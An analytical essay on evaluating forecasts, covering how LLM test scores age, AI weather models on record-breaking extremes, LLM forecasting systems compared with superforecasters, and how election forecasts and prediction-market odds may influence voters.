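Even a clean test measures performance only on past data. In *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026) measured how quickly test scores lose their predictive value. They ran 19 open language models on 12 datasets with dated examples, such as patents to classify and medical questions to answer. The models stayed fixed, so any change in their scores came from the data. For each year, they checked how well a model's score on data from one to eight years earlier predicted its score on that year's data.

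Errors in predicting a model's accuracy grew steadily with the age of the evaluation, and the largest errors grew most. The latest year's score predicted the next year's with about a third less error than the average of all earlier years did. With monthly data, the reduction was about a fifth. These results parallel the case for quick updating, but here the series being forecast is a model's accuracy. In the monthly data, exponential smoothing and every other forecasting method tested did even better than repeating the latest score.

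Better predictions of accuracy do not always lead to a better choice of model. With yearly data, methods that took time into account roughly halved the share of choices that lost more than two percentage points of accuracy. With monthly data, using the latest score as the prediction for the next month improved the predictions but not the choice, because much of the error was common to all the models. A harder month, for example, can lower every model's accuracy without changing their ranking.

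Most of these tasks involve classifying or answering questions about text, so the rates of ageing may not carry over to traffic or epidemics. Favouring recent test data also conflicts with the need to test models on rare changes. Last month's errors may best predict next month's routine accuracy, but if the last long road closure was four years ago, an operator can only use data from that time to test how a model handles one. The operator can give recent periods more weight when measuring accuracy in ordinary conditions and keep every past disruption as a separate test case.

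### A protocol for comparing models

An operator could combine these lessons as follows:

1. Before running anything, write down who will use the forecast, what kinds of error cost them most, and which regimes to report separately.
2. Use test data from after the release of the newest model, and save each figure as first published. If older data are needed to cover rare disruptions, report those results separately and state which models may have seen them.
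3. Move the origin through the whole test period, with outcomes arriving as late as they would in practice.
4. Include a seasonal naive forecast and a historical average, and score them on exactly the same cases as the models.
5. For each regime, report the average error, the worst week, the number of weeks until errors return to their earlier level, and the coverage and width of the intervals.
6. Plot the rolling difference in loss between the leading models and apply the fluctuation test.
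7. Estimate uncertainty by resampling whole days or weeks, and state how many separate changes the test contains. A year of hourly forecasts with two road closures has thousands of errors but only two recoveries.
8. Repeat the comparison on new data at regular intervals, and before switching models.

If people act on the forecasts, the result of step 5 reflects their reactions as well as the model's skill, whichever measure you use.

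The costs in step 1 resolve much of the disagreement about which measure to use. If each extra minute of error costs a delivery firm the same amount, average error is the right measure. A hospital that can cope with small errors but not with a large shortage of beds should care more about error in the worst week. Someone who can switch to another source of forecasts during a disruption needs to know how long to use it. A commuter with a train to catch needs prediction intervals that stay reliable while conditions are changing.

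A measure also has to predict how well models will cope with later changes. Researchers could test this on many series that each contain several changes with known dates. They would rank models by each measure on the earlier changes, then check which ranking best predicts users' losses in the later ones. If the model with the mildest worst week in one disruption is no more likely than the others to have the mildest worst week in the next, even the hospital would have little reason to choose a model by its worst week. The study would need records of the losses that forecast errors caused, as well as the errors themselves.

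## Whether AI forecasters hold up in conditions missing from their training data

Tests on past disruptions show how a model copes with changes that have happened before, but not how it handles conditions missing from its training data, such as a day hotter than any on record. Weather is a good place to study such conditions because a forecast does not change the day's temperature, so people's reactions to the forecast cannot explain a model's failure on a record day.

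### Evidence that weather models fail on unprecedented extremes

A conventional weather forecast starts from an estimate of the atmosphere's current state, then solves the equations of atmospheric motion in small time steps. The equations apply to a record temperature just as they do to any other. AI weather models instead learn from several decades of past weather how the atmosphere changes over 6 or 12 hours. To forecast further ahead, they use each output as the input for the next step. Most train on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model.

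This training does not guarantee sensible forecasts outside the range of the data. Sun and others (2025) tested this by removing the strongest tropical cyclones from a model's training data. The retrained model could not forecast storms of that strength.

Zhang and others (2026) instead tested three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, on real record-breaking weather. They used ERA5 data from 1979 to 2017 to define local records for heat, cold and wind, then checked how well the models forecast later weather that broke them. For comparison they used HRES, a single high-resolution forecast from the physics-based model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). The AI models underestimated both how often records would be broken and by how much, and their errors grew with the margin by which a record was broken. Zhang and others took this as a sign that such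 models have a structural difficulty with extrapolation. Beucler, Neelin and colleagues still call poor performance on unprecedented extremes a fundamental limitation of AI weather models in their October 2026 review, *Artificial Intelligence Pathways from Weather to Climate*.

### Why record days are an unfair test of an average

Developers train GraphCast and similar models to give a single forecast that minimises squared or absolute error. With squared error, the best single forecast is the average of all the outcomes still possible. Beucler and colleagues explain that this smooths out extremes because a model that puts a storm in slightly the wrong place is penalised twice, once for missing the storm where it occurred and once for predicting it where it didn't.

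Suppose that in certain summer conditions the afternoon temperature is equally likely to be 34, 36, 38, 40 or 42 °C, and the local record is 39 °C. A forecast of 38 has an expected squared error of 8, the lowest possible. If it is judged only on days that break the record, when the outcomes are 40 and 42, it is 3 degrees too low on average. On days above 41 °C, it is 4 degrees too low. It also never predicts a record, although 40% of days in these conditions set one. A perfect forecast of the average therefore shows every pattern that Zhang and others reported, without any failure to extrapolate. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument in general form.

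Selecting days by their outcome also rewards exaggeration, a problem statisticians call the forecaster's dilemma. On record days, a forecaster who always says 42 has an average squared error of 2, compared with 10 for the forecast of 38. Over all days, the exaggerated forecast has an average squared error of 24, compared with 8 for the forecast of 38.

Unlike the AI models in Zhang's weather study, HRES is meant to follow one possible course of the weather, so it can reach extremes that an average smooths away. This helps it predict records about as often as they occur, but does not by itself make its forecasts more accurate. In the example, a forecast that picked one of the five temperatures at random would have an expected squared error of 18 on record days, compared with 10 for a forecast of their average.

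In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) found that HRES had a much lower error on record days than the average of ECMWF's ensemble, a set of 50 forecasts from slightly different starting conditions. They attribute this to the smoothing caused by averaging. But HRES was above the ensemble average on more than 80% of these occasions, while a random forecast from the ensemble would be above it only about half the time, so HRES must have had some other advantage too. Its finer detail may have helped, the ensemble may have been too cool, or HRES may have benefited because the reference temperatures came from the same forecasting system.

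A fairer test uses a threshold fixed in advance and scores the forecast probability of exceeding it every day, whether or not the record falls. In the example, a forecaster who honestly reports a 0.4 probability of a record has an expected Brier score of 0.24, while one who always claims to be certain of a record has an expected score of 0.6. If only record days were scored, the forecaster claiming certainty would get a perfect 0 and the honest one 0.36.

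### Record heat in 2022

A model that produces an ensemble can supply such probabilities. If 16 of 64 members are above the record, the forecast probability of a record is 25%. Newer AI models produce ensembles directly. Wessel and colleagues compared two of them, Google's WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen, with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. They scored forecasts for every land area in 2022 and counted as a record any temperature above the 1979–2017 maximum for that place, month and hour. They also included the physics-based ensemble with a standard statistical correction, since weather services rarely publish raw model output.

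The table shows the reduction in Brier score for forecasts of record heat three days ahead, compared with the raw physics-based ensemble. It also shows how often a record exceeded every member of an ensemble, and the ratio of records that occurred to records forecast.

| Ensemble | Reduction in Brier score | Records above every member | Records per record forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics-based, raw | – | 39–45% | 1.48 |
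| Physics-based, corrected | 14% | 9–16% | 0.72 |
| WeatherGen | 21% | 11–21% | about 0.95 |
| WeatherNext 2 | 24% | 9–17% | 0.97 |

The share of heat records that exceeded every ensemble member's forecast is calculated only from days when a record occurred, so an ensemble can lower this share by predicting too much heat. The corrected physics-based ensemble seems to have done this, since it predicted about 39% more records than occurred. WeatherNext 2 missed about as few records while predicting roughly the right number, which is much better evidence of skill.

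During the heatwave of July 2022, London was hotter at midday on the 19th than on any comparable day from 1979 to 2017. In forecasts made twelve hours earlier, every member of the physics-based ensemble was still too cool, while the AI ensembles, especially WeatherGen, gave substantial probability to temperatures near the observed one. The AI models did less well for Brussels, where their early forecasts were too hot.

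The AI models' advantage shrank from about 30% 12 hours ahead to between 14% and 18% five days ahead. It also varied by region. For records in Australia and the southern mid-latitudes, WeatherGen's advantage was only 1–2%, while WeatherNext 2's was 9–12%.

A temperature above the 1979–2017 maximum is not necessarily new to the model, which is one weakness of this test. According to Van Velthoven and colleagues, Google trained the version of WeatherNext 2 behind the 2022 forecasts on data up to 2021, so the training data may have included temperatures as extreme as some of the "records". To exclude such cases, the researchers counted only temperatures beyond the 1979–2021 range.

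### Further beyond the record

Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four AI ensembles on heat, cold and wind. Their main score adds up the Brier scores for every threshold from the record upwards (or downwards, for cold), so it reflects both whether a record is broken and by how much. Two days ahead, the four AI ensembles scored 18–34% better than the physics-based ensemble for record heat and 34–41% better for record cold. Ten days ahead, the gains were 2–10% for heat and 9–17% for cold.

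They then raised the threshold to two standard deviations beyond the record, where one standard deviation is the typical year-to-year variation in a month's maximum. For heat two days ahead, the AI models' advantage grew to 55–62%. This is limited evidence that they can extrapolate, because much of the advantage comes from the weakness of the physics-based ensemble. The ensemble predicted heat this extreme 8.3 times as often as it occurred, so an AI model could do much better just by raising fewer false alarms. Only 28 cases of such heat occurred, counting each grid cell and time separately, and several may belong to the same heatwave.

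For WeatherNext 2, about 99% of the gain at the ordinary heat record came from days without a record. On days when the record was broken, its full forecast distribution scored 3% worse than the physics-based ensemble's, and 18% worse at two standard deviations beyond the record. That comparison again selects days by outcome, so it favours an ensemble that predicts too many extremes. Even so, better tail scores do not prove better forecasts of record days. The evidence is stronger for extreme cold, where all four AI models also reduced the part of the error that came from extremes that did occur, at two standard deviations beyond the record and two days ahead.

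Record wind was harder for the AI models. Two days ahead, three of the four scored 16–19% better than the physics-based ensemble, but the fourth, a deliberately small model called GenCast-mini, scored 29% worse. Ten days ahead, for wind two standard deviations beyond the record, WeatherNext 2 and another model, U-Cast, were about 5% worse than the ensemble. Only one model, ArchesWeatherGen, stayed ahead at every lead time and threshold.

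### When the reference data decide the winner

Thermometers don't cover every grid cell, so researchers compare forecasts with a reconstruction of the weather. Wessel and colleagues mainly used ECMWF's estimate of conditions at the start of each forecast. That estimate showed 795,818 cases of record heat in 2022, counting each place and time separately. ERA5, another reconstruction, showed 622,799, and only 317,268 cases appeared in both.

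Judged against ERA5, the physics-based ensemble had a better Brier score for records than the two AI models at 72 hours ahead, when most of the forecasts were for the night. At 84 hours, when most were for the day, the AI models again scored better. A version of GenCast trained only on ERA5 showed the reverse pattern in 2020, consistent with models' tendency to do best on the kind of data they learned from. It beat the physics-based ensemble when judged against ERA5, but did worst of all the models against ECMWF's starting estimates.

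Wessel and colleagues therefore also used readings from 5,778 weather stations. WeatherNext 2 still had the advantage, but it was only 10% at 72 hours, compared with 24% in the main test. At 84 hours, its advantage on the station data was 19%. The AI ensembles missed about half of the station records entirely, and the physics-based ensemble missed 62–63%. A grid cell averages over an area, so some of these misses probably reflect local conditions that no global model can represent.

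The choice of reference data also matters for the original claim of failure. Van Velthoven and colleagues retested GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi on record-breaking weather from 2020. For record heat and cold, all three had lower errors than HRES when ERA5 supplied the true temperatures, but HRES had the lowest errors when ECMWF's starting estimates supplied them. For the strength of record winds, HRES had lower errors with every reference, although the AI models were competitive across all days. The original claim therefore has weak support for temperature and better support for wind.

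The 2022 studies cover one year and, judging by their published versions, have not yet been peer reviewed. They compare whole forecasting systems, so they don't isolate the effect of missing training data. The AI models also need a physics-based system to estimate the starting conditions. A local record can be ordinary elsewhere. If Paris reaches a temperature that is common in Madrid, a global model's training data already includes such heat, although not in Paris.

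A decisive test would repeat Sun's experiment with an ensemble model. Researchers would train one copy on all the data and another on the same data with every heatwave above a certain strength removed, anywhere in the world. They would then compare both copies' forecasts of those stronger heatwaves with station readings. If the two copies did about equally well, the model could extrapolate. If the second copy did much worse, the model's success in 2022 would depend on similar heat in its training data. The same comparison for wind and tropical cyclones would need more than one year of data, because the strongest storms are rare.

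Beucler and colleagues note that AI models often get a cyclone's track roughly right for a few days but make the storm too weak, as does ERA5, the data they are trained on. Errors in intensity can therefore come from flawed training data as well as missing training data, and training on more storms would not fix them if ERA5 makes those storms too weak as well. In forecasts of Typhoon Saola in 2023, a small additional model used the surrounding weather in the AI forecast to recover much of the lost skill for wind speed.

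### How a language model forecasts the news

Developers train a language model on text up to a certain date, its training cutoff, and its parameters then stay the same. Without further information, the model answers questions about next month as if nothing had happened since the cutoff.

Changes in German law provide a clear example, although the models were answering questions rather than forecasting. Until the end of 2024, a tenant objecting to the termination of a lease had to send a signed letter, but since January 2025 an email has been enough. In *Asking For An Old Friend*, Prior, Schultz and Grabmair (2026) tested models on such changes made after their training cutoffs and found that the models' answers became much worse when they could not look anything up. Ordinary web search did not reliably help. Giving the models only the version of the law in force on the relevant date worked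 much better.

Forecasting systems use search for the same reason. The company Cassi AI has one of the most accurate systems, which works roughly as follows. Take the question of whether an EU country will restrict the building of data centres by September:

1. The software breaks the question into smaller ones, such as which parliaments are considering a ban, and writes search queries for them.
2. It retrieves recent pages and discards those that are irrelevant or out of date.
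3. Several language models read what is left and make their own forecasts.
4. Another language model examines their reasoning and produces a final forecast.

Repeating the third step with a single model would not be enough, because a model tends to repeat its mistakes. Ma and colleagues asked each question three times, and Claude Opus 4.6 gave the same wrong answer every time on 18% of the questions.

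Questions whose outcomes are not yet known are the best test of such systems because they avoid most of the leakage that affects backtests. *AI forecasting in 2026* describes a backtest in which one system had a Brier score of 0.108, compared with 0.111 for the median forecast of a group of superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments. The same system's live test had only 64 questions, too few to distinguish its accuracy from that of the market prices.

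### Live results against human forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) runs ForecastBench, a continually updated set of live questions. Software generates its "dataset questions" from economic, financial and other data series. Its "market questions" come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms and often concern one-off events.

Superforecasters had a clear lead over language models for a long time. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, the best language model, GPT-4.5, had a Brier score of 0.101, compared with 0.081 for superforecasters. Its later update, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, put the gap at 0.017 and projected from the trend that the two would reach parity in November 2026, with a 95% interval from January 2026 to November 2027.

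Parity came somewhat earlier than the central estimate. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi, xAI and Google DeepMind were no longer statistically distinguishable from superforecasters in accuracy. AI systems had already caught up on dataset questions in May. On market questions, Cassi's system became the first named AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast.

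"Statistically indistinguishable" is a weaker claim than "equally good", because a test can miss a real difference when there is too little data. The age of the human forecasts weakens the comparison further, since FRI last collected superforecasts in 2024. The newest models and the original superforecasters have no questions in common, so FRI has to adjust their scores for difficulty. In a simplified example, if the superforecasters scored 0.08 on old questions where a reference method scored 0.13, and an AI system now scores 0.10 on questions where the reference scores 0.15, they count as equal because both are 0.05 better than the reference. This is fair only if the same margin represents the same skill in 2024 and 2026.

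*Not So Fast*, by Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasts, calls the baseline a frozen snapshot. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer, but FRI itself acknowledges that the comparison becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment also argued in the spring that early rankings were unstable. Its *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* (2026) pointed out that four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on the preliminary leaderboard in March 2026, but only one did in April, after more questions had resolved.

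A more serious objection is that ForecastBench gives entrants the current market price on market questions, so an entrant could do quite well by copying it. In a forum post, *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) found that 442 of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench as of 11 August had scored worse than the price. None had beaten it by more than luck could explain, though a Cassi system and the superforecasters' median came closest. Correcting for the number of forecasters is essential here, because about 26 of the 527 would pass an ordinary 5% test by chance even if none had any skill.

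This makes parity on market questions weaker evidence of forecasting skill, since the people who set the price had already done much of the forecasting. It does not show that Cassi's system copies the market, and the superforecasters did not reliably beat the price either. Paleka and colleagues describe a similar problem with search, where a language model may find and repeat a published human forecast.

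The forecasting platform Metaculus compares humans and AI systems in its tournaments. In February 2026, Metaculus (2026) reported that its professional forecasters were still ahead and projected that AI systems would pass them by mid-2027. These professionals are a stronger comparison group than the entrants to the seasonal Metaculus Cup, which is open to everyone. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reported that an AI system won the Cup for the first time on 5 September, with other AI systems second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. Jeffrey Liang built the winning system in under 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars, and it beat four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

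The win is good evidence that AI systems can compete with strong amateurs, but weaker evidence about the best humans, who may not have entered. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with one of the competing start-ups, compares such results to exhibition matches. The format may also favour software, because the Cup rewards entrants for being close to the answer for as long as possible, and a program can check the news every hour for four months. Luck matters too, since, as Paleka and colleagues point out, a forecaster can improve its chance of finishing first by betting everything on one outcome of a major event and making all related forecasts fit. The AI systems' three places in the top five make pure luck less likely, but systems built on similar language models may make similar bets.

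### Accuracy as the training cutoff recedes

Every live question concerns events after the model's training cutoff. But the results above do not show how accuracy changes as more time passes after the cutoff, because developers keep replacing their models with ones that have both later cutoffs and better reasoning.

Ma and colleagues provide indirect evidence from a backtest of questions that resolved between March and September 2026. The four models tested both with and without search scored 11 to 19 points higher out of 100 when given permitted search results. With search, GPT-OSS 120B, whose recorded cutoff was January 2024, scored only 2 points lower than Claude Opus 4.6, whose recorded cutoff was February 2026. The gap would probably have been larger if missing two years of news did great damage that search could not repair.

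The two models differ in much more than their cutoffs, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the cutoff. The test also rewarded fresh news more than background knowledge. Models could retrieve pages published up to the day before each question's recorded resolution date, when the latest reports often make the answer fairly clear. A forecast a year ahead depends more on general knowledge of how governments, firms and markets behave, which search may do less to update.

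Language models may also lose accuracy at different rates on material that appears after their training. Prior and colleagues cite work on news, research papers and Wikipedia edits in which newer models were more capable overall but often declined faster. It is unclear whether this also happens to forecasts made with search.

Researchers could test how well an AI forecaster copes with conditions missing from its training data by keeping one model unchanged for two years and asking it new questions every month, with and without search. They would compare its forecasts with those of a fixed statistical baseline. If the model without search started 0.02 Brier points worse than the baseline and ended 0.06 worse, while the same model with search stayed 0.03 better throughout, search would be making up for the model's increasingly outdated training data.

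### Topics, news and conditional questions

Search can also make forecasts worse. Karkar and Chopra (2026), in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, gave four language models 150 yes-or-no questions from the first half of 2025, 25 on each of six topics. The models answered each question once without news and once with up to ten news excerpts from before the question was created. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, first without and then with news.

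| Topic | GPT-5 | GPT-4.1 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entertainment | 52 → 56 | 64 → 44 | 68 → 56 | 68 → 40 |
| Finance | 56 → 60 | 40 → 68 | 44 → 56 | 48 → 52 |
| Geopolitics | 84 → 84 | 88 → 76 | 84 → 80 | 84 → 80 |
| Politics | 64 → 72 | 72 → 68 | 68 → 64 | 64 → 68 |
| Sports | 52 → 56 | 60 → 56 | 48 → 60 | 48 → 64 |
| Technology | 68 → 68 | 72 → 64 | 68 → 52 | 64 → 48 |
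| All six | 63 → 66 | 66 → 63 | 63 → 61 | 63 → 59 |

News helped all four models on finance but hurt three of them badly on entertainment. Overall, only GPT-5 gained from it. Each question counts for four percentage points within a topic, so most of the individual changes could be due to chance.

News sometimes led a model to the wrong answer. Asked whether US tariffs on China would exceed 150% by the end of June, one model correctly answered no, but changed its answer to yes after reading headlines that such a rise was likely. Another question was whether applications to a programme called MATS would open in March. The model correctly took MATS to be an academic programme when it had no news, but after reading news it took MATS to be the Mid-America Trucking Show and got the answer wrong. Both errors resemble those of a model that updates quickly and fits noise in recent data.

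Karkar and Chopra also report Brier scores, but some are hard to trust. Without news, GPT-4.1 answered 88% of geopolitical questions correctly, yet its Brier score was 0.40. If it had given "yes" a probability of at least 50% whenever it answered "yes" and at most 50% whenever it answered "no", each correct answer would have scored at most 0.25 and each wrong one at most 1. Its average score could then not have exceeded 0.88 × 0.25 + 0.12 × 1 = 0.34. The models probably sometimes stated their confidence in the answer "no", which the scoring then treated as the probability of "yes".

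The high accuracy on geopolitics may also be a poor measure of skill. Many geopolitical questions are about whether something dramatic will happen by a deadline. A forecaster who always answers no is usually right, but will be wrong when conditions change.

Conditional questions, such as how a change of government would affect the chance of a stock market crash, are a harder test because they require some understanding of causes. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that FRI tested language models on such questions about a year earlier and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Experts consulted for the article expected gradual improvement and thought that AI systems were still behind the best superforecasters. FRI is preparing a new benchmark for conditional questions.

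AI forecasters are largely untested on long-range questions. The Metaculus Cup covers about four months. The Hindustan Times quotes a forecaster at the AI start-up Mantic who believes human judgment still has an edge over periods of years, but capable AI forecasters have not existed long enough for anyone to check.

Live results therefore show that AI forecasters can handle a steady flow of new events, most of which resemble earlier ones. For example, a model with a 2025 cutoff has not seen the results of a 2026 election, but its training data covers many earlier elections. To test whether AI forecasters cope with new kinds of conditions, researchers would have to label questions as familiar or unfamiliar before the outcomes are known, for example by having judges rate how closely each situation resembles past cases. They would then compare AI systems with superforecasters separately on each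 group. Both sides would have to answer the same questions on the same day, without seeing a market price. FRI planned a new round of superforecasts for autumn 2026, which could provide the human forecasts. If the AI systems matched the superforecasters on familiar questions but fell behind on unfamiliar ones, their current parity would depend on events continuing to be of familiar kinds.

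## How far forecasts change the outcomes they predict

Most questions used to test AI forecasters concern events that the forecasts can hardly influence. An election forecast or a hospital's risk score, however, reaches people who can change the outcome. The forecast's effect is hard to measure because nobody sees what would have happened without it.

A forecaster's accuracy record cannot show how far the forecasts changed the outcomes. Suppose a forecaster gives each of 100 candidates a 90% chance of winning, and 90 of them win. Without the forecasts, the same 90 might have won. Or only 80 might have won, because the forecasts drew voters to the favourites, or 97, because the forecasts made the favourites' supporters complacent. The forecaster's record is the same in all three cases. If only 70 candidates win, the reason is also unclear, since the forecasts may have kept the candidates'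 supporters at home or the forecaster may have been overconfident.

### How to identify an effect

The most reliable method is to decide at random who sees the forecast. A road operator could publish its travel-time forecast on 50 randomly chosen mornings and keep it secret on another 50. Suppose trips take 30 minutes on average with publication and 20 without. If trip times have a standard deviation of 5 minutes, the standard error of the difference is

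5 × √(1/50 + 1/50) = 1 minute,

so chance alone would almost never produce a gap of ten minutes. The operator should still record the forecasts it keeps secret, because comparing them with the outcomes shows how accurate the model is when nobody reacts to it.

Drivers who read a forecast in the app on Monday may remember it on Tuesday, when the operator publishes nothing. The operator can avoid this by randomising whole weeks or towns, but it must then calculate the result's uncertainty from the number of weeks or towns, not drivers.

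When nobody will agree to withhold forecasts, a decision threshold can help researchers estimate their effect. Suppose schools give extra help to every student whose predicted chance of graduating is below 50%. Students at 49% and 51% are nearly alike, but only those at 49% get help. If 62% of students just below the threshold graduate and 55% of those just above it do, the help probably raised graduation by about seven percentage points. This method, called a regression discontinuity design, fails if something else also changes at the threshold or if teachers can push a student's score across it. It also doesn't measure the effect on students far from the threshold.

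The design needs a lot of data, because only cases near the threshold count. With 400 students on each side and a graduation rate of around 50%, the 95% interval for the difference is about seven points either way, so even the gap in the example might be due to chance. To measure the effect to within two points, researchers would need about 4,800 students on each side.

Researchers can sometimes measure a forecast's effect by using an unplanned change, such as a change in when the forecast comes out. *Projecting Confidence* (Westwood, Messing and Lelkes, 2020) describes a study of French overseas territories, some of which used to vote after exit polls from the mainland were public. Turnout was 12 percentage points lower when people voted after the exit polls came out.

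### Win probabilities and turnout

Simon's theorem of 1954 dealt with voters who switch candidates because of a forecast. A forecast can also affect whether people vote at all. In a standard model from political science, a person votes if

P × B + D > C,

where P is the perceived chance of casting the deciding vote, B the benefit if the preferred candidate wins, D the satisfaction of doing one's civic duty, and C the cost of voting. A forecast that makes the result look certain lowers P.

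Whether an election result looks certain depends on how the forecaster presents the forecast. In July 2026, Tufts Now (2026) reported a poll of Maine's Senate race with the Democrat at 49% and the Republican at 46%, while bettors on the prediction market Polymarket gave the Democrats a 68% chance of winning the seat. The two figures are compatible, but a reader who mistakes 68% for a share of the vote will expect a landslide.

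To test how people read election forecasts, Westwood and colleagues showed 4,151 Americans a prediction for an invented Senate race, given as an expected vote share, a probability of winning, or both. In their setup, an expected share of 55% corresponds to an 87% chance of winning. On average, people shown the 55% share expected the candidate to get 56.5% of the vote, while those shown the 87% chance expected 64.6%. About 9% of those who saw only the probability gave nearly the same number as their estimate of the vote share.

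About 93% of participants said they would vote, whichever version they saw. Saying so costs nothing, however, so Westwood and colleagues ran a second experiment in which voting cost money. Each of 1,171 participants received $15 and played five rounds:

1. The software assigned the participant to one of two teams.
2. It showed an expected vote share and a probability of winning for the team. Both numbers were partly random.
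3. The participant could pay $1 to vote, which supposedly raised the team's chance of winning.
4. The participant gained $2 if the team won and lost $2 if it lost.

When the probability of winning was 20 points away from 50%, participants voted 3.4 percentage points less often than when it was 50%. At 40 points away, they voted 6.9 points less often, with a 95% interval from 3.6 to 10.2. The vote share had no detectable effect on how often they voted.

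Participants seem to have judged roughly whether the race was still open. They were not carefully calculating their chance of deciding the result. One vote can change a participant's winnings by $4, so it is worth more than $1 only if its chance of deciding the result is above 25%. That chance shrinks as the group grows, but participants reacted to the forecast in the same way whether they believed the group had 32 members or 512.

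A fall in turnout changes the winner only if it affects the two sides differently. Westwood and colleagues found no evidence that players on the leading team reacted differently from players on the trailing team. Suppose a million people can vote, 51% of them prefer candidate A, and 60% of each side would normally turn out. A then wins by 306,000 votes to 294,000. If a 90% forecast lowers turnout on both sides by 6.9 points, A still gets 51% of the vote. If it lowers turnout only among A's supporters, A gets about 271,000 votes and loses. If it reaches a third of A's supporters and nobody else, A gets about 294,300 votes, almost a tie.

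A forecast's effect on an election depends as much on who sees it as on how strongly they react. Westwood and colleagues found that the websites publishing probability forecasts in 2016 had mostly left-leaning readers, and that Democrats were especially likely to expect an easy win. Hillary Clinton lost Michigan by 0.2% and Pennsylvania by 0.7%. Forecasts could have changed the result in states this close, but this evidence doesn't show that they did.

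The game probably overstates how much forecasts affect real elections. Its players had little reason to feel a civic duty towards a team they had just joined, so D was close to zero. Many real voters vote out of duty even in a hopeless race, and only people who are nearly indifferent between voting and staying home can react to a change in P.

The field evidence is mixed. Westwood and colleagues cite an experiment in which phone calls about a close race raised turnout among those who answered, and two in which postcards had no effect, though perhaps few people read them. In US surveys, people who expected one candidate to "win by quite a bit" were about 2.5% less likely to vote. This correlation may not be causal, since people with little interest in an election may also have vaguer ideas about how close it is.

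### Betting odds in the 2026 midterms

On prediction markets such as Kalshi and Polymarket, traders buy contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so a price of 66 cents works as a forecast of about a 66% chance. Pew Research Center's *How the 2026 Midterms Played Out on Kalshi and Polymarket* (2026) put trading on that year's US elections at $2.7 billion. News outlets used the odds in their coverage, so many more people saw them than traded on them.

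The Brennan Center for Justice, a US law and policy institute, supported an experiment on how voters interpret prediction market odds. *New Study Finds Prediction Markets Are Influencing Voters* (Lee, 2026) reports that the odds changed which candidates voters consider electable. According to *Studie*, from the Swedish business site Dagens PS, nearly 2,000 people who said they were registered to vote judged invented candidates for Congress. They named a candidate with Kalshi odds of 67% as the likely winner 10 percentage points more often than one with odds of 50%. The difference was 20 points for a candidate with odds of 84%.

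Participants followed the odds even though only 19% of them thought prediction markets were accurate, compared with 37% who thought opinion polls were. Warnings about the markets did not change how much participants relied on the odds.

The title of Lee's article goes further than the experiment, which measured beliefs about who would win, not votes. Naming the favourite as the likely winner is also not irrational. Someone who fully trusted the market and knew nothing else would always name the candidate given a 67% chance, so a rise of 10 points suggests that most participants gave the odds little weight.

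It is uncertain how much expecting an easy win lowers turnout. As a rough calculation, suppose odds of 84% make an additional 20% of people expect an easy win, and that this expectation causes a drop of 2.5 percentage points in a person's chance of voting, as the survey correlation would suggest. Turnout then falls by 0.2 × 2.5 = 0.5 points. In Westwood and colleagues' game, the same probability, 34 points above even odds, would lower voting by almost 6 points. That is more than ten times the first estimate, and neither estimate comes from an election in which researchers controlled who saw the odds.

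Kalshi defended its markets in general terms before the vote. It described its odds as a complement to polls and pointed out that a probability does not guarantee an outcome, according to *Prediction markets open new front for US election misinformation*, an AFP report in The Straits Times. The company also argued that other buyers cancel out any attempt to manipulate the price. Fortune (2026) explains that wealthy partisans might try to manipulate it by buying a candidate's contracts to make the candidate look like a winner, and that the other side's supporters might then stay at home.

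Kalshi's argument about manipulation is plausible for large markets but weaker for small ones. Pew Research Center counted about 34,000 election markets in 2026, up from 2,300 in 2024, and many had so little trading that a modest sum could move the price. The local broadcaster WGCU's *Prediction markets gambled on political bets for the general election* (2026) reports that Florida's race for governor attracted $44 million on Kalshi, while one of the state's congressional races attracted only about $32,000. The weakness of large markets is publicity. The political science site Good Authority relays a scenario in which one presidential candidate's price surges in October 2028 and CNN, a partner of Kalshi, covers the surge in great detail.

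Since the vote on 3 November, the debate has been mostly about accuracy. Polymarket claimed that its favourites on the day before the vote won 98.4% of races. In UA.News' *Kalshi claims 98% accuracy in US election forecasts*, Ross Dalke of the University of Wisconsin–Madison objected that such early figures cover only races already called, which may be the easier ones to predict. He added that many results were predictable anyway. A New York Times analysis quoted in Political Wire's *How Accurate Were the Prediction Markets?* (2026) found that the markets did no better than poll-based forecasts for most of the campaign, but better close to Election Day.

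Neither these figures nor the markets' errors show how much forecasts influence outcomes. The watchdog group Campaign for Accountability examined Kalshi's odds in 645 primaries. In the competitive ones, underdogs won about 30% more often than the odds implied, according to *Betting on the Ballot* (HR NEWS, 2026). The odds could have made the favourites' supporters complacent, but traders could also have overrated the favourites.

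Francesca Hong's loss to David Crowley in Wisconsin's August 2026 Democratic primary for governor was probably too large an upset for complacency to explain. *Prediction markets' reputation comes back to earth after surprise result in Wisconsin* (Grigera Naón, 2026) describes her odds as overwhelming, and Talking Points Memo's *'Prediction' Markets Get Trounced in Hong's Defeat* reports that the last two public polls had her 22 and 25 points ahead. Leaving other candidates aside, a 22-point lead means 61% against 39%. For complacency alone to reverse it, more than a third of Hong's voters would have had to stay at home while all of Crowley's turned out. It is far more likely that the polls were wrong and that traders relied on them.

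Odds can also affect how people react to a result. The Republican Spencer Pratt was the markets' favourite to reach the final round of Los Angeles's mayoral election. When he lost the primary in June 2026, right-wing influencers cited the odds as evidence of fraud, according to The Straits Times.

### Published predictors of stock returns

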